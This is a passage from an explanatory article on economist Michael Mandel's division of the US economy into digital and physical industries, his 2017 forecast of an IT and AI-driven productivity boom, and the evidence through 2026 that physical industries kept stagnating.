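# Michael Mandel on AI and Productivity in Physical Industries

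## How Mandel divides the economy into digital and physical industries (2016–2017)

The economist Michael Mandel has argued since 2016 that slow productivity growth in the United States is mainly a problem in what he calls the physical industries, which include factories, building sites, hospitals, shops and trucking. Mandel is vice president and chief economist of the Progressive Policy Institute (PPI) in Washington, which Mandel (2024) describes in a CV as a "centrist think tank", and he was earlier chief economist of the magazine BusinessWeek, according to PPI's *Michael Mandel* page. The economics blog Conversable Economist credits him with writing about a "new economy" in the mid-1990s, before the official statistics showed the boom. He counts AI among the technologies that could bring the physical industries the gains that computers brought to banks and publishers.

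### What productivity measures

Labor productivity is output per hour worked. Suppose a workshop sells $1 million of cabinets a year and pays other firms $400,000 for timber, hardware and power. The remaining $600,000 is its value added, the part that its own people and machines produced. If its people work 10,000 hours that year, labor productivity is $60 an hour. If better saws raise value added to $630,000 the next year, with hours and prices unchanged, labor productivity rises 5%, to $63 an hour.

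Some of that 5% comes simply from having more equipment. To separate it out, economists multiply the growth of each input by the input's share of costs. Suppose capital takes a third of the workshop's costs, labor takes the rest, and the quantity of capital has grown 6%:

multifactor productivity growth = 5% − (1/3 × 6%) − (2/3 × 0%) = 3%

This remainder is multifactor productivity, which many economists call total factor productivity. Economists use it as a stand-in for innovation, though it includes everything the measured inputs miss. Fernald and Wang (2015), in *The Recent Rise and Fall of Rapid Productivity Growth*, list research, management, public infrastructure and the replacement of weak firms by strong ones among its sources. Multifactor productivity also rises and falls with the business cycle, because a firm that keeps its staff through a slump gets less work out of them.

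### Sorting industries by what they deliver

Economists who studied information technology (IT) had usually divided industries into those that make it, those that use it and those that do not. Mandel and Swanson (2017), in *The Coming Productivity Boom*, thought this scheme out of date, because by then every industry was using computers for essential work. Mandel and Bret Swanson, who runs the research firm Entropy Economics, looked at the form of the output instead. A private industry is digital if its main output "can be easily provided in digital form" and the internet can carry it anywhere in the world. It is physical if it currently provides its output mainly in physical form. Their lists run as follows:

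- Digital: computer and electronics manufacturing; publishing; film, music, television and other entertainment; telecom; internet search and social media; finance and insurance; professional and technical services such as law, accounting, design and programming; management of companies; administrative and support services.
- Physical: all other manufacturing; agriculture; mining; construction; transportation and warehousing; wholesale and retail trade; real estate; education; health care; hotels and restaurants; recreation.

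The classification depends on what a firm produces, not on how much computing it does. Mandel (2016) had drawn nearly the same line a year earlier in *Long-term U.S. Productivity Growth and Mobile Broadband*, giving the example of a construction company, which is physical because it sells buildings, even though it may use computers. Film-making is digital because the finished product is a file, even though a film needs actors and sets.

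Mandel's 2016 figures were somewhat different. He put productivity growth from 2000 to 2014 at 2.8% a year in digital industries and 0.9% in physical ones, and the digital share of private employment at 17%, compared with 25% in the 2017 report. Most of the difference in employment share probably comes from administrative and support services, which are only on the 2017 list of digital industries. That category includes temporary staff, so a temp whose agency sends them to a warehouse counts as a digital worker.

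The Technology CEO Council commissioned the 2017 report, according to the Council's press release, *U.S. on the Cusp of a Productivity Boom* (2017). The Council is an advocacy group for technology companies, which at that time included Dell, IBM, Intel and Oracle. These companies sell the equipment and software that Mandel and Swanson wanted physical industries to buy. The sponsor's interest is a reason for care with the report's interpretation more than with its numbers, because the underlying data come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, a government statistical agency.

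### The information gap

Mandel and Swanson's main figures fit in a small table.

| | Digital industries | Physical industries |
|---|---|---|
| Share of private employment | 25% | 75% |
| Share of private-sector GDP | 30% | 70% |
| IT investment, 1998 | $173 billion | $127 billion |
| IT investment, latest figure in the 2017 report | $352 billion | $151 billion |
| Productivity growth per year, 2000–2015 | 2.7% | 0.7% |

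IT investment here means computers, communications equipment and software. Digital industries made $352 billion, or 70%, of the recent $503 billion total, and physical industries made the other $151 billion, or 30%. In 1998 the shares were 58% and 42%. Digital industries accounted for $179 billion, or 88%, of the $203 billion increase in IT investment over the period. Physical industries employ three times as many people, so digital industries invest about seven times as much per worker. Mandel and Swanson call this difference the "information gap".

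The productivity figures measure real value added per full-time employee, which tracks output per hour as long as working hours hold steady. Over fifteen years, growth of 2.7% a year raises output per worker by 49%, while growth of 0.7% a year raises it by 11%.

Some physical industries did worse than the average. Health care's total productivity gain over the fifteen years was less than a tenth of the gain for physical industries as a whole. In manufacturing outside computers and electronics, the stock of IT equipment had barely grown since 2000. Mandel also calculated from National Science Foundation survey data that 15% of companies in digital industries had introduced a new or much improved product between 2009 and 2011, compared with 8% in physical industries.

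The investment figures somewhat overstate the gap because they leave out technology that firms rent or use up. Physical industries spent more than $330 billion on such goods and services in 2015, over twice their IT investment. Mandel and Swanson attribute the recent rise to cloud computing, where firms pay for computing by use instead of owning servers. But part of the rise seems to come from electronic components that manufacturers build into their products, which this spending includes. Makers of cars and other transportation equipment account for $29 billion of the $102 billion increase after 2010, and a chip in a dashboard may do nothing for the productivity of the factory that installs it. Digital industries still spent far more on these goods and services in Mandel's 2016 figures, at $12,000 per worker against $2,600 in physical industries.

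### Other explanations of the slowdown

By 2017, American productivity growth had been disappointing for a decade. Fernald and Wang estimated that it averaged about 1.5% a year from the early 1970s to 1995, more than twice that from 1995 to 2003, and near 1.5% again afterwards. Mandel and Swanson had to show why the information gap explained this better than existing accounts did.

Robert Gordon of Northwestern University had the gloomiest view. In *The end of economic growth*, Gordon (2016) argued that progress since 1970 had mostly affected entertainment, communications and information handling, which together accounted for only about 7% of GDP in 2014. Food, clothing, housing and transport had changed far less. He treated the surge of 1994–2004 as a single event, in which offices replaced paper and filing cabinets with software. In *Perspectives on The Rise and Fall of American Growth*,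 Gordon (2016) left that decade out and averaged the other years since 1970 to get 1.38% a year. He then subtracted 0.18 points for slower gains in education and forecast 1.2% a year to 2040.

Mandel and Swanson summarize Gordon's view as the claim that IT is "a spent force". That is harsher than what he holds, since he expects innovation to continue at its recent pace and objects to critics who accuse him of declaring it over. The two sides largely agree on the facts, as Gordon's narrow sphere covers nearly the same industries as Mandel's digital sector. They disagree about why IT stayed within those industries, which data from before 2015 could not settle. Gordon thinks the big gains from computers have already come. Mandel and Swanson think the tools for the rest of the economy had only just arrived, because turning a newspaper into data is easy, but doing the same for a spinning jet engine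 or a buried oil field requires cheap sensors, fast wireless networks and software that can interpret images.

The argument from John Fernald of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco is harder to rebut because it uses industry data. Fernald (2014), in *Productivity and Potential Output Before, During, and After the Great Recession*, examined 60 industries and found that multifactor productivity growth in American business fell from 2.19% a year in 2000–2004 to 0.63% in 2004–2007, before the financial crisis. He then excluded housing, finance, natural resources and IT producers, and ranked the remaining industries by how much they relied on IT. Productivity growth slowed most in the industries that relied on IT most, and hardly slowed in the two groups that relied on it least. He interprets this to mean that firms reorganized around computers, made a large gain, and then ran out of easy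 improvements.

Mandel and Swanson quote Fernald's conclusion and reply that the country has too little IT "in the right places". This does not refute the finding, because if a shortage of IT had caused the slowdown, the industries with the least IT should have slowed the most. The two claims can both be true, though. Fernald explains why growth fell after 2004, while Mandel's 2.7% and 0.7% are averages over fifteen years, and an industry that was always slow adds nothing to a slowdown. They also group industries differently, with Fernald counting wholesale trade, utilities and chemicals as heavy IT users and Mandel counting them as physical industries.

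In an appendix to the 2017 report, Mandel and Swanson compare 2004–2014 with 1998–2004. They find that IT capital and multifactor productivity in physical industries together added 0.71 percentage points less to yearly GDP growth in the later period, compared with a drop of 0.4 points for digital industries. But physical industries are more than twice as large, so the same slowdown there takes more off GDP growth. Only 0.15 of the 0.71 points came from the IT capital effect, meaning growth from workers having more computers, communications equipment and software. That effect fell further in digital industries, by 0.29 points. The other 0.56 points came from multifactor productivity, a remainder that Mandel and Swanson credit to IT although it includes much else. They also left out computer manufacturing, where Fernald found most of the late-1990s productivity burst among IT producers.

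William Baumol's theory of "cost disease", which is decades older than the slowdown, holds that some services, such as teaching and nursing, consist largely of people's time, so their productivity can hardly rise. As these services take up more of the economy, they drag down average productivity growth. Gordon cites a similar point from the economic historian Gregory Clark, who imagines fourteenth-century workers doing many of today's cooking, serving and cleaning jobs after very little training. Mandel and Swanson reasonably answer that productivity growth has also slowed in manufacturing, which Baumol's theory does not cover. Manufacturing labor productivity grew 4.6% a year in the decade to 2006 and 2.1% in the decade after, and they suspect heavy regulation. They also point to two procedures that patients pay for themselves and can shop around for. The price of Lasik eye surgery has fallen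 since the late 1990s, and the price of cosmetic surgery has risen more slowly than prices in general, while health care prices overall rose about twice as fast as inflation. This evidence is weaker, because prices can also fall when competition squeezes profits, and laser surgery is very different from the bedside care that Baumol's argument concerns. Mandel and Swanson allow that care of the elderly may stay labor-intensive "for now".

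The last possibility is that productivity never slowed and the statistics missed the gains, for instance from free online services. Mandel and Swanson side with the skeptics of this explanation, including Fernald. He takes an estimate that free internet goods are worth $300 billion a year to users, about 2% of GDP, and notes that even if all of that value had appeared within one decade, it would have added only 0.2 percentage points a year to growth. Statisticians also missed a great deal in earlier decades. These arguments address the slowdown in the whole economy, but they do less to support the comparison between the digital and physical sectors. That comparison is distorted if statisticians measure software well and hospital care badly, even if neither measurement has changed over time. Mandel and Swanson themselves mention "huge problems" in measuring the quality of health care.

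### Where the split strains

Computer manufacturing clearly doesn't fit with the digital industries. Laptops can't be sent over the internet, and by the 2017 definition a factory that makes them belongs with other factories. Its classification matters because, as Mandel and Swanson note, manufacturing's productivity gains have been concentrated among computer and technology makers. Counting these manufacturers as digital raises the digital average and lowers the physical one. Mandel and Swanson exclude them from the digital side of the appendix calculation, but not from the headline 2.7% figure.

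Mandel and Swanson list retail as a physical industry, but they note in a footnote that related research sometimes puts e-commerce in the digital sector. E-commerce could fit either category because it combines digital orders with physical deliveries. The word "currently" in the definition also complicates classification, since Mandel and Swanson expect many physical firms and industries to become digital as they adopt IT. If researchers reclassify each industry as digital once it succeeds, the physical sector will always consist of industries that have not yet succeeded, and it will look stagnant however much IT helps the others.

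Mandel's claim about cause and effect grew stronger between 2016 and 2017. In 2016 he wrote that slow growth "is correlated with" the failure of physical industries to make good use of digital technology. A year later the information gap had become "a key source" of stagnation, and in a Financial Times podcast, *Michael Mandel on the case for productivity optimism*, Mandel (2017) argued that the stagnation would end once physical industries invested in IT as digital ones had. The figures would look the same if the causation ran the other way, with firms buying little IT because it would have done little for them. Mandel and Swanson's account of the delay gives some support to this, since companies were right to hold back if the sensors and software for a jet engine or an oil field did not exist until recently. A third factor could also have held down both investment and productivity. Conversable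 Economist suggests that many firms were busy moving production abroad, that hospitals and schools cling to established practice, and that the recession put companies off investing.

Retail and wholesale trade offer a partial test of IT's effect on physical industries, because they did invest in it. Mandel and Swanson count them among the biggest IT spenders before the financial crisis, and their productivity grew more than 4% a year between 1995 and 2005. So IT can raise productivity in industries that move goods. Growth then dropped to between 1% and 2%. Mandel and Swanson blame the last stage of delivery, where a driver still has to find a parking space and ring the doorbell. Fernald had also used retailing as an example of an industry that reorganized once around faster information and had only smaller gains left to make.

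## The 2017 forecast of a productivity boom

In *The Coming Productivity Boom*, Mandel and Swanson forecast that, starting in 2017, IT would add 0.7 percentage points a year to American economic growth, with the whole gain coming from physical industries. They argued that the tools these industries needed had only just become affordable, and they pointed to several industries where change seemed to have begun. They derived the 0.7-point figure in a short appendix.

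### Why the physical industries would catch up

The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The gains appeared in the 1990s, after firms had reorganized around computers and the internet. Mandel and Swanson expected physical industries to follow the same path a generation later.

In their account, a firm needs cheap sensors, fast wireless networks, software that interprets images, computers that can analyze terabytes of data in real time, and AI that makes decisions. They consider each of these necessary, which would explain why progress in one or two had not been enough. By 2017 they thought the whole set was coming within reach, partly because of cloud computing. In his 2016 memo, Mandel had given examples of what might follow, such as snowplows that drive themselves around the clock and tiny pumps that control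 a patient's insulin.

Mandel and Swanson distinguish the IT capital effect, where workers do the same job with better equipment, from a multifactor effect, which comes from doing things that were impossible before. For example, mobile networks led to smartphones, which led to apps for navigation and shopping. They think physical industries had mostly used IT to cut costs and had missed the larger gains from new products and business models. They also say a firm can't become productive merely by "throwing IT at it". This makes the forecast harder to fulfill, because reorganizing a hospital is much harder than buying computers for it.

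### Evidence from four industries

Motor vehicles took 15.8% of American household spending in 2015, more than twice as much as groceries, so cheaper transport would noticeably raise living standards. As evidence that IT could make transport cheaper, Mandel and Swanson cite Cramer and Krueger's *Disruptive Change in the Taxi Business* (2016), which used data from Uber and taxi authorities to compare how much of their driving Uber and taxi drivers did with a paying passenger. In Los Angeles the share was 64% of miles for Uber and 41% for taxis, and in Seattle it was 55% and 39%. For three other cities, Cramer and Krueger could compare only working time. Uber's share of time with a passenger was 44% higher in Boston and 41% higher in San Francisco, but only about 4% higher in New York, where taxis easily find passengers on crowded streets. Averaging all five cities, they calculated that an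 Uber driver could charge 28% less than a taxi driver and still earn the same revenue per hour.

It is less clear how much of this gain comes from IT. Cramer and Krueger call their estimates "suggestive" and name four likely causes: better matching of drivers with passengers, Uber's larger scale, its flexible hours and prices, and rules, unrelated to technology, that stop taxis from picking up passengers outside their licensed area. The Seattle taxi figure is also an average of two years. It fell from 45.7% in 2013 to 32.6% in 2014, perhaps because Uber was taking customers from taxis. Using only the 2013 figure reduces Uber's advantage from 41% to about 20%. Further gains are also limited, since a car that was never empty would carry passengers only 56% farther than Uber's Los Angeles average. Larger gains would require removing the driver, and in 2017 autonomous cars were still experimental.

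Shale drilling, a very physical industry that escaped stagnation, is a stronger case because its gains were large enough to change national output. US oil production rose from 5 million to 9 million barrels a day in about five years, and natural gas production, steady since 1970, rose more than 50%. Mandel and Swanson call the boom "largely an information technology phenomenon", because drillers use three-dimensional computer models to find the rock and guide the drill. *The Disconnect between Productivity and Profits in U.S. Oil and Gas Extraction* (Liberty Street Economics, 2022), by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that multifactor productivity in oil and gas extraction rose by slightly over 70% between 2011 and 2019, while hours worked fell.

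Computers may explain only part of the increase in drilling productivity. The Kansas City Fed (2019) found that a typical new well produced 20,000 barrels in its first year in 2000 and more than 150,000 in 2017. Wells had become about twice as long, and each foot yielded roughly two and a half times as much oil. The Kansas City Fed attributes the higher yield both to better technology and to heavier use of sand and similar materials, which help fracture the rock and release the oil. Drillers also concentrate on their best sites when prices fall, which raises average productivity until prices recover. Neither bank estimates how much computer modeling contributed. Multifactor productivity growth also fell quickly, from nearly 10% a year in 2011–2016 to 2.3% in 2016–2019. Liberty Street Economics links the drop to the fact that almost every driller had by then adopted fracking.

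Retail had its boom earlier, when computers improved ordering and inventory control. Delivery then became the bottleneck, because local trucking had become only slightly more productive. Part of this bottleneck comes from how statisticians count work. They leave out the unpaid time shoppers spend driving to a store, but they count a delivery driver's hours as labor. Measured productivity can therefore fall when delivery replaces shopping trips, even if the total time spent also falls. Mandel and Swanson hoped that drones, automatic restocking of household supplies and 3D printing at home would remove the bottleneck. In 2017 these were still plans, so there was no data on how they affected productivity. Retail therefore shows that IT can transform the office work of a physical industry while leaving its physical work much the same.

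Mandel and Swanson expected productivity to surge most in health care, where it had hardly grown since 2000. In 2016 the number of health care workers grew 2.5%, while the population grew 0.7%. They predicted that phones and sensors would replace many office visits, that AI would help doctors choose treatments, and that scientists would design drugs by computer. The price of sequencing a human genome had already fallen from $100 million in 2001 to about $5,000. But cheaper sequencing was a research tool and had not yet made hospitals more productive. They also described IBM's Watson Health as already successful at helping doctors treat cancer patients, and IBM belonged to the council that commissioned their report.

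Mandel and Swanson's main evidence that treatment itself can get cheaper is Lasik eye surgery. A decade earlier, the health researcher Ha Tu had told a congressional subcommittee, in *Potential for More Effective Price Shopping for Medical Services by Consumers* (2006), that the price of conventional Lasik had fallen nearly 30% in ten years, after inflation, and that newer versions gave better results. Both findings support Mandel and Swanson. However, Tu attributed the lower price to the large number of eye surgeons who could enter the market and the ease of getting a quote over the phone. Lasik takes 10 to 15 minutes per eye, and nobody needs it urgently. Patients rarely compared prices for fertility treatment, nose surgery or dental crowns, though they largely paid for these themselves too. Lasik is therefore a poor guide to what would happen in a hospital.

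### How the forecast works

Mandel and Swanson based the calculation on a new set of government accounts, not on the four cases. The accounts divide growth in each of 63 industries into contributions from several kinds of capital, two kinds of labor, and multifactor productivity. Mandel and Swanson added the IT capital effect to multifactor productivity and called the sum the total IT effect. The table shows the result for physical industries, which here include government but not real estate.

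| Contribution to yearly GDP growth, in percentage points | 1998–2004 | 2004–2014 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT capital effect | 0.27 | 0.12 | −0.15 |
| Multifactor productivity | 0.34 | −0.22 | −0.56 |
| Total | 0.61 | −0.10 | −0.71 |

They then assume that the total returns to its 1998–2004 level in 2017 and stays there for 15 years. This raises yearly GDP growth from 2%, the usual forecast at the time, to 2.7%. If GDP in 2016 is 100, then by 2031 it reaches:

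at 2% growth: 100 × 1.02^15 = 134.6

at 2.7% growth: 100 × 1.027^15 = 149.1

The faster-growing economy ends up 10.8% larger, which they round to 11%. Their baseline implies a GDP of about $25 trillion in 2031, measured in 2016 dollars, so the difference is worth $2.7 trillion that year. Over the whole period, they expect workers to earn an extra $8.6 trillion and governments to collect an extra $5.8 trillion.

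Mandel had published the same 0.7 points, 11% and $2.7 trillion in 2016, using a different calculation. He assumed that productivity growth in physical industries would double from 0.9% to 1.8% a year. Since these industries produce about three-quarters of private output, an extra 0.9 points there adds nearly 0.7 points to overall growth. The agreement between the two calculations only weakly supports the forecast, because both assume the size of the rebound. The 2016 memo also contains a useful estimate of the cost. Digital industries spent almost seven times as much per worker on technology and telecom as physical ones, and Mandel calculated that cutting that ratio to two would take another $1.2 trillion of spending, or 7% of GDP. Mandel and Swanson give no such estimate for the 2017 forecast.

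### How much of the rebound depends on IT

If the IT capital effect alone recovered, GDP in 2031 would be about 2.2% higher, or less than $0.6 trillion. The other four-fifths of the rebound is multifactor productivity, which doesn't have to come from IT. The decade from 2004 to 2014 included the Great Recession, which would have hurt firms' multifactor productivity no matter how much they had spent on computers.

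The years 1998–2004 are also a high benchmark. They include the end of the 1990s technology boom and the reorganization of retail, and Fernald regarded the slower growth that followed as a return to normal. Mandel and Swanson accept a similar explanation for digital industries, whose contribution to growth fell from 0.64 to 0.24 points. They suggest that the first effects of the internet may simply be settling to a sustainable pace. They do not explain why the same reasoning would not apply to physical industries.

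A more cautious forecast would use both periods. Liberty Street Economics reports that industries with unusually strong multifactor productivity growth in one period tend to have weak growth in the next, so neither strong nor weak growth is likely to last. Physical industries' total IT effect averaged about 0.17 points over all sixteen years. A return to this average would add 0.27 points to yearly growth and make GDP in 2031 about 4% higher, instead of 11%.

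The starting date is another assumption. Mandel and Swanson note that productivity growth sped up within two or three years in the 1990s, and that early statistics did not show it. Officials first estimated 1996 growth at 0.7% and later revised it to 2.7%. A boom could therefore have been under way in 2017 without anyone knowing. But they also expected connected machinery to take two decades to spread through manufacturing, which is hard to reconcile with a full rebound in the first year. The boom did not arrive on schedule, and a five-year delay would reduce the 2031 gain to about 7%.

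### Would the boom destroy jobs?

Some forecasters in 2017 feared that robots and AI would soon put many people out of work. Mandel and Swanson replied that higher productivity lowers prices, so customers buy more and firms need more workers. Between 1996 and 2016, employment grew 29% in digital industries and 20% in physical ones, although productivity rose much faster in digital industries. Mandel told a Los Angeles Times columnist that these fears were as mistaken as nineteenth-century worries about electrification, according to the Progressive Policy Institute's *Don’t stress over robots; a bright new economy is being born* (2017).

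Swanson and Mandel (2017) made the argument in the Wall Street Journal in May 2017, writing in *Robots Will Save the Economy* that most workers suffered from too little technology. Hours worked had risen 9.6% in digital industries since December 2007 and 5.6% in physical ones. E-commerce had added 397,000 jobs, while traditional stores had lost the equivalent of 76,000 full-time jobs. They argued that the least productive factories were the most exposed to low-wage foreign competition.

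These figures show that fast productivity growth and job growth can occur together, but not that one causes the other. Swanson and Mandel note that without health care, hours in physical industries rose only 3%. Much of the growth in physical work therefore came from health care, where productivity barely grew, which is the reverse of the pattern they found between the two sectors. Their example of oil and gas, where hours rose 17% after 2007, depends on the years they chose. According to Liberty Street Economics, hours in oil and gas extraction fell between 2011 and 2019 even as output more than doubled, because prices dropped and companies had little reason to hire.

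Swanson and Mandel were also more confident about driverless trucks in the op-ed than in the report. In the op-ed, they predicted that the trucks would need many more mechanics because they would spend more hours on the road. In the report, they had added that safer vehicles would have fewer collisions and need fewer repairs, and they left the net effect on transport jobs open. Their broader point was that people who spend less on transport can spend more on other things, which creates jobs elsewhere. That may well be true of total employment, but it is little help to truck drivers who cannot easily do the new jobs.

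### Policies and reception

Mandel and Swanson thought government policy would largely determine how fast IT spread. They proposed these changes:

- Taxes: a lower corporate rate, and immediate deductions for the full cost of new equipment.
- Regulation: a commission to find and remove outdated rules, especially in health care, transport and energy.
- Networks and research: more radio spectrum for commercial use, fewer rules on broadband investment, better cybersecurity, and generous research funding.
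- Workers: more relevant education, lifelong training, apprenticeships, more skilled immigration, and health and retirement benefits that people can keep when they change jobs.

Some of these policies would help physical industries more directly than others. Taxi rules are a good example of regulation that wastes drivers' time, and remote-controlled machines need wireless capacity. Mandel had estimated in 2016 that the country might need four times as many cell sites by 2030. A lower corporate tax rate would also benefit profitable digital companies, including the technology firms that commissioned the report. Immediate deductions reward only firms that invest. The forecast does not quantify the effect of any of the policies, so readers cannot tell how much of the 0.7 points depends on them.

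Late in 2017 the forecast won support from researchers at the Brookings Institution, who had scored 545 occupations by the digital skills they require. Brookings' *Is the nation’s 10-year productivity slump almost over?* reports that between 2010 and 2016 productivity grew 3.9% a year in the IT sector and 2.6% in media, but only 0.7% in health care and 0.3% in advanced manufacturing. Productivity fell in construction, restaurants and basic manufacturing. This supports Mandel's division of the economy with evidence based on workers' skills instead of companies' investment.

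Brookings found it "hard to disagree" with the prediction that physical industries were about to change, and recommended more training and tax incentives for buying IT. It was optimistic partly because industries employing half the workforce had adopted so little digital technology, which left plenty of room to improve. But there had been just as much room throughout the slump, so this was no reason to expect improvement to begin in 2017.

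## Why physical industries kept stagnating after 2017

The boom that Mandel and Swanson forecast for physical industries did not arrive. In early 2024 Mandel wrote that American labor productivity had grown only 1.6% a year since 2019, and that agriculture, construction, utilities and manufacturing had "persistently pulled down" the average. He was writing in *America's Productivity Disappointment* (2024), a symposium in The International Economy where economists and investors advised the next president.

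The table compares his figures with official ones through 2024. The right-hand column comes from *Total factor productivity increased in 12 out of 21 major industries* (2026), by the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). The middle column uses the same data and subtracts growth in labor input from growth in output, which roughly gives labor productivity growth. In transportation and warehousing, for example, output grew 1.0% a year and labor input grew 3.0%, so output per unit of labor fell about 2% a year.

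| Growth per year since 2019 | Labor productivity, Mandel (2024) | Output per unit of labor, to 2024 | Multifactor productivity, to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 0.5% | 2.2% | 1.7% |
| Construction | −1.3% | 0.4% | −0.7% |
| Utilities | 0.4% | −1.0% | −0.2% |
| Manufacturing | −0.1% | −1.0% | −0.1% |
| Transportation and warehousing | not given | −2.0% | −0.4% |
| Health care and social assistance | not given | 1.3% | 0.7% |
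| Retail | 3.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| Information | 5.2% | 5.1% | 1.8% |

The columns differ most for agriculture and construction. Both did well in 2024, which was too late for Mandel's article to include. BLS also includes purchased materials and services in an industry's output. Builders' purchases grew 3.4% a year, so the part of the work they did themselves grew more slowly than their output. BLS published these figures in December 2025 and revised them in March 2026 to include new employment data (*Revised Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries*, 2026), so small differences between industries deserve little weight.

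### How far the forecast missed

The forecast needed physical industries to add 0.7 percentage points a year to economic growth. In *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025), BLS calculates how much each part of the economy added to private-sector growth through multifactor productivity. Goods producers (farms, mines, utilities, builders and all manufacturers except computer makers) added nothing from 2007 to 2019 or from 2019 to 2024. The total for all industries rose from 0.6 points a year in the first period to 0.9 in the second. Professional and technical services, which Mandel counts as digital, account for 0.2 points of that increase.

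Overall productivity growth has picked up. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) puts the trend at 2.5% a year, compared with less than 2% between 2009 and 2019. Manufacturing has contributed little to this increase. In the third quarter of 2026, according to BLS's *News Releases*, labor productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in nonfarm business but only 0.3% in manufacturing.

Productivity trends have differed across the industries that Mandel and Swanson used as examples in 2017. Output per hour in oil and gas extraction grew 7.1% a year from 2019 to 2025, while it fell in 54 of 80 detailed manufacturing industries, according to BLS's *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026) for manufacturing and mining. Labor productivity in health care grew slowly, with a stronger gain of 3.3% in 2024. Most transport industries became less productive. BLS reports in its *Productivity and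 Costs by Industry* (2026) for services that output per hour fell 4.7% a year in air transport, 4.1% in warehousing and 3.6% among couriers between 2019 and 2025. Trucking gained 1.0% a year.

Construction is the hardest to judge. BLS's *Construction Labor Productivity* (2025) covers four kinds of building work that employ about an eighth of the sector's workers. Since 2019, productivity has risen in housing and industrial building and fallen in road building. In industrial building it rose 45.7% in 2023, which is far too fast to come from better building methods. These figures leave out subcontractors' hours, and BLS economists found that productivity growth is usually lower when those hours are included. Every project is also different, which makes it hard to separate higher prices from better buildings.

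In March 2026 Mandel told an interviewer that productivity growth in the physical sector "has slowed down to close to zero", while the information sector was growing rapidly. PYMNTS's *AI Policy Shifts From Innovation to Economic Payoff* also quotes him as saying "We can't do that again", which the reporter explains as a reference to the failure to spread productivity gains beyond the information sector. The reporter paraphrases him as saying that earlier expectations had been too optimistic, so it is unclear how directly Mandel was admitting a mistake of his own. "Close to zero" fairly describes goods producers, but it looks too low for the physical industries as he defined them in 2017, which included retail and health care.

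Mandel's remedy had also changed. In 2017 he expected companies to buy the new tools once they became affordable, but in the 2024 symposium he proposed a "two-pronged" policy. For the lagging industries, he wanted the government to fund applied research that would turn new technology into products for small farmers, builders and manufacturers, such as a chatbot to help farmers make decisions as the climate changes. This suggests a different diagnosis from the information gap, because buying more of the existing tools would have done little good if small firms could not use them. He also suspected that a lack of competition was holding back innovation in these industries. For the leading industries, he wanted regulators to deal with anticompetitive conduct but otherwise support growth. He noted that productivity in the European Union's information and communications sector, which was regulated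 more aggressively, had grown only 1.5% a year from 2019 to 2023.

Mandel could still argue that the forecast failed because the investment never happened. BLS capital figures partly support this, although they include buildings and machinery and so are only a rough guide to IT spending. Between 2019 and 2024, capital input grew 6.4% a year in information and 5.7% in professional and technical services, but only 1.8% in construction, 1.7% in manufacturing and 1.5% in transportation and warehousing. However, multifactor productivity grew 2.5% a year in mining while capital shrank, and fell slightly in utilities while capital grew 2.8% a year.

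### Whether retail supports the thesis

By 2024 Mandel ranked retail beside information as a "leading-edge" sector and pointed to heavy investment in broadband, data centers and e-commerce warehouses. If retail still counts as a physical industry, it supports his thesis. But moving it to the leading group makes the remaining physical industries look worse, even if nothing about them has changed.

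In *Why AI Is Not About to Kill the Job Market*, Mandel (2025) describes how e-commerce changed retail, which turned out to be "fundamentally a logistics business". Storing, packing and delivering goods took more investment and more people than running a website. Many people had expected websites to wipe out millions of retail jobs. The number of retail sales jobs did fall 15–20%, but retail, fulfillment and local delivery together added 1 million jobs between 2017 and 2024.

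This makes retail's productivity figures harder to interpret, because the statistics may count much of the new work in other industries. In *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026) for wholesale and retail trade, BLS reports that output per hour at online and mail-order sellers grew 12.6% a year from 2019 to 2025, as output doubled and hours barely changed. Over the same six years, hours worked rose by nearly half in warehousing and by about a third among couriers. An online shop that pays other companies to store and deliver its goods can look extremely productive because its hours don't include those companies' packers and drivers. Some of those warehouses serve factories and ordinary shops, so e-commerce explains only part of the increase in warehousing hours.

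A rough calculation suggests that the whole chain of retailers, warehouses and couriers became more productive. It employs about 19 million people, so Mandel's extra million jobs represent growth of roughly 5% over seven years, while retail output grew about 18% in just the last five of those years. Multifactor productivity, which counts purchased services as an input, rose less, by 1.4% a year between 2019 and 2024. Nearly all of that gain came in 2024, when it jumped 6.0% after rising only about 1% in total over the previous four years.

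Retail therefore supports the thesis only in part, as it did before 2017. Measured productivity fell in warehousing and delivery as both expanded. Part of that fall may reflect a change in the work, because sending single parcels to homes takes more labor than sending pallets to shops.

### Imports and the decline of factory output

Economists have studied manufacturing more closely, and their explanations mostly don't involve a shortage of IT. Mandel and Swanson had disputed Robert Gordon's pessimism about IT, but Gordon now attributes much of the slowdown to imports. In *Does the Import Invasion Explain the Disappearance of Productivity Growth*, Gordon and Ryu (2026) used government data on output and hours in 19 manufacturing industries. Official labor productivity in manufacturing grew 3.3% a year from 1987 to 2010, then fell 0.3% a year until 2023. They argue that the trouble started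 earlier, because factory output was no higher in 2023 than in 2000, while real GDP had grown 57%.

Gordon and Ryu argue that imports closed factories and reduced the profits of the survivors, which then cut spending on equipment and research. In their view, productivity held up at first because the least efficient plants were the ones that closed, but it stopped growing later because the remaining plants were held back by a lack of investment and new ideas. To test the link between imports and output, they compared the rise in each industry's import share between 1989 and 2005 with its output growth between 2000 and 2010. Across the 18 industries other than computers, the correlation was −0.69, so output generally did worst where imports gained most. Furniture output, for example, fell 38% between 2000 and 2010.

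This correlation concerns output, and the link to productivity is weaker. In 2018 imports made up 5% of the American market for petroleum products and 97% of the market for clothing. Yet after 2005 productivity growth fell by about 6 percentage points in petroleum and 4 in clothing. It slowed in all 19 industries, including those with little foreign competition. Gordon and Ryu accept that imports explain part of the slowdown, but also cite regulation, a shortage of skilled workers, diminishing returns to research and the small effect of robots.

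If they are right, factories spent little on IT partly because their industries were declining. A furniture maker losing customers to imports has less money for software and less reason to buy it, and cheaper sensors would not have brought those customers back.

### Leading firms slowed too

A shortage of IT would be a more convincing explanation if the leading manufacturers had kept improving while the others fell behind. In *The Anatomy of the U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Slowdown*, Lashkari and Pearce (2026) looked for this pattern by combining official industry data with the accounts of publicly traded companies from 1987 to 2022. They defined leaders as the tenth of firms in each industry with the most employees. They also separated the rest of manufacturing from the four industries whose labor productivity grew fastest before 2007, which included computers and transportation equipment.

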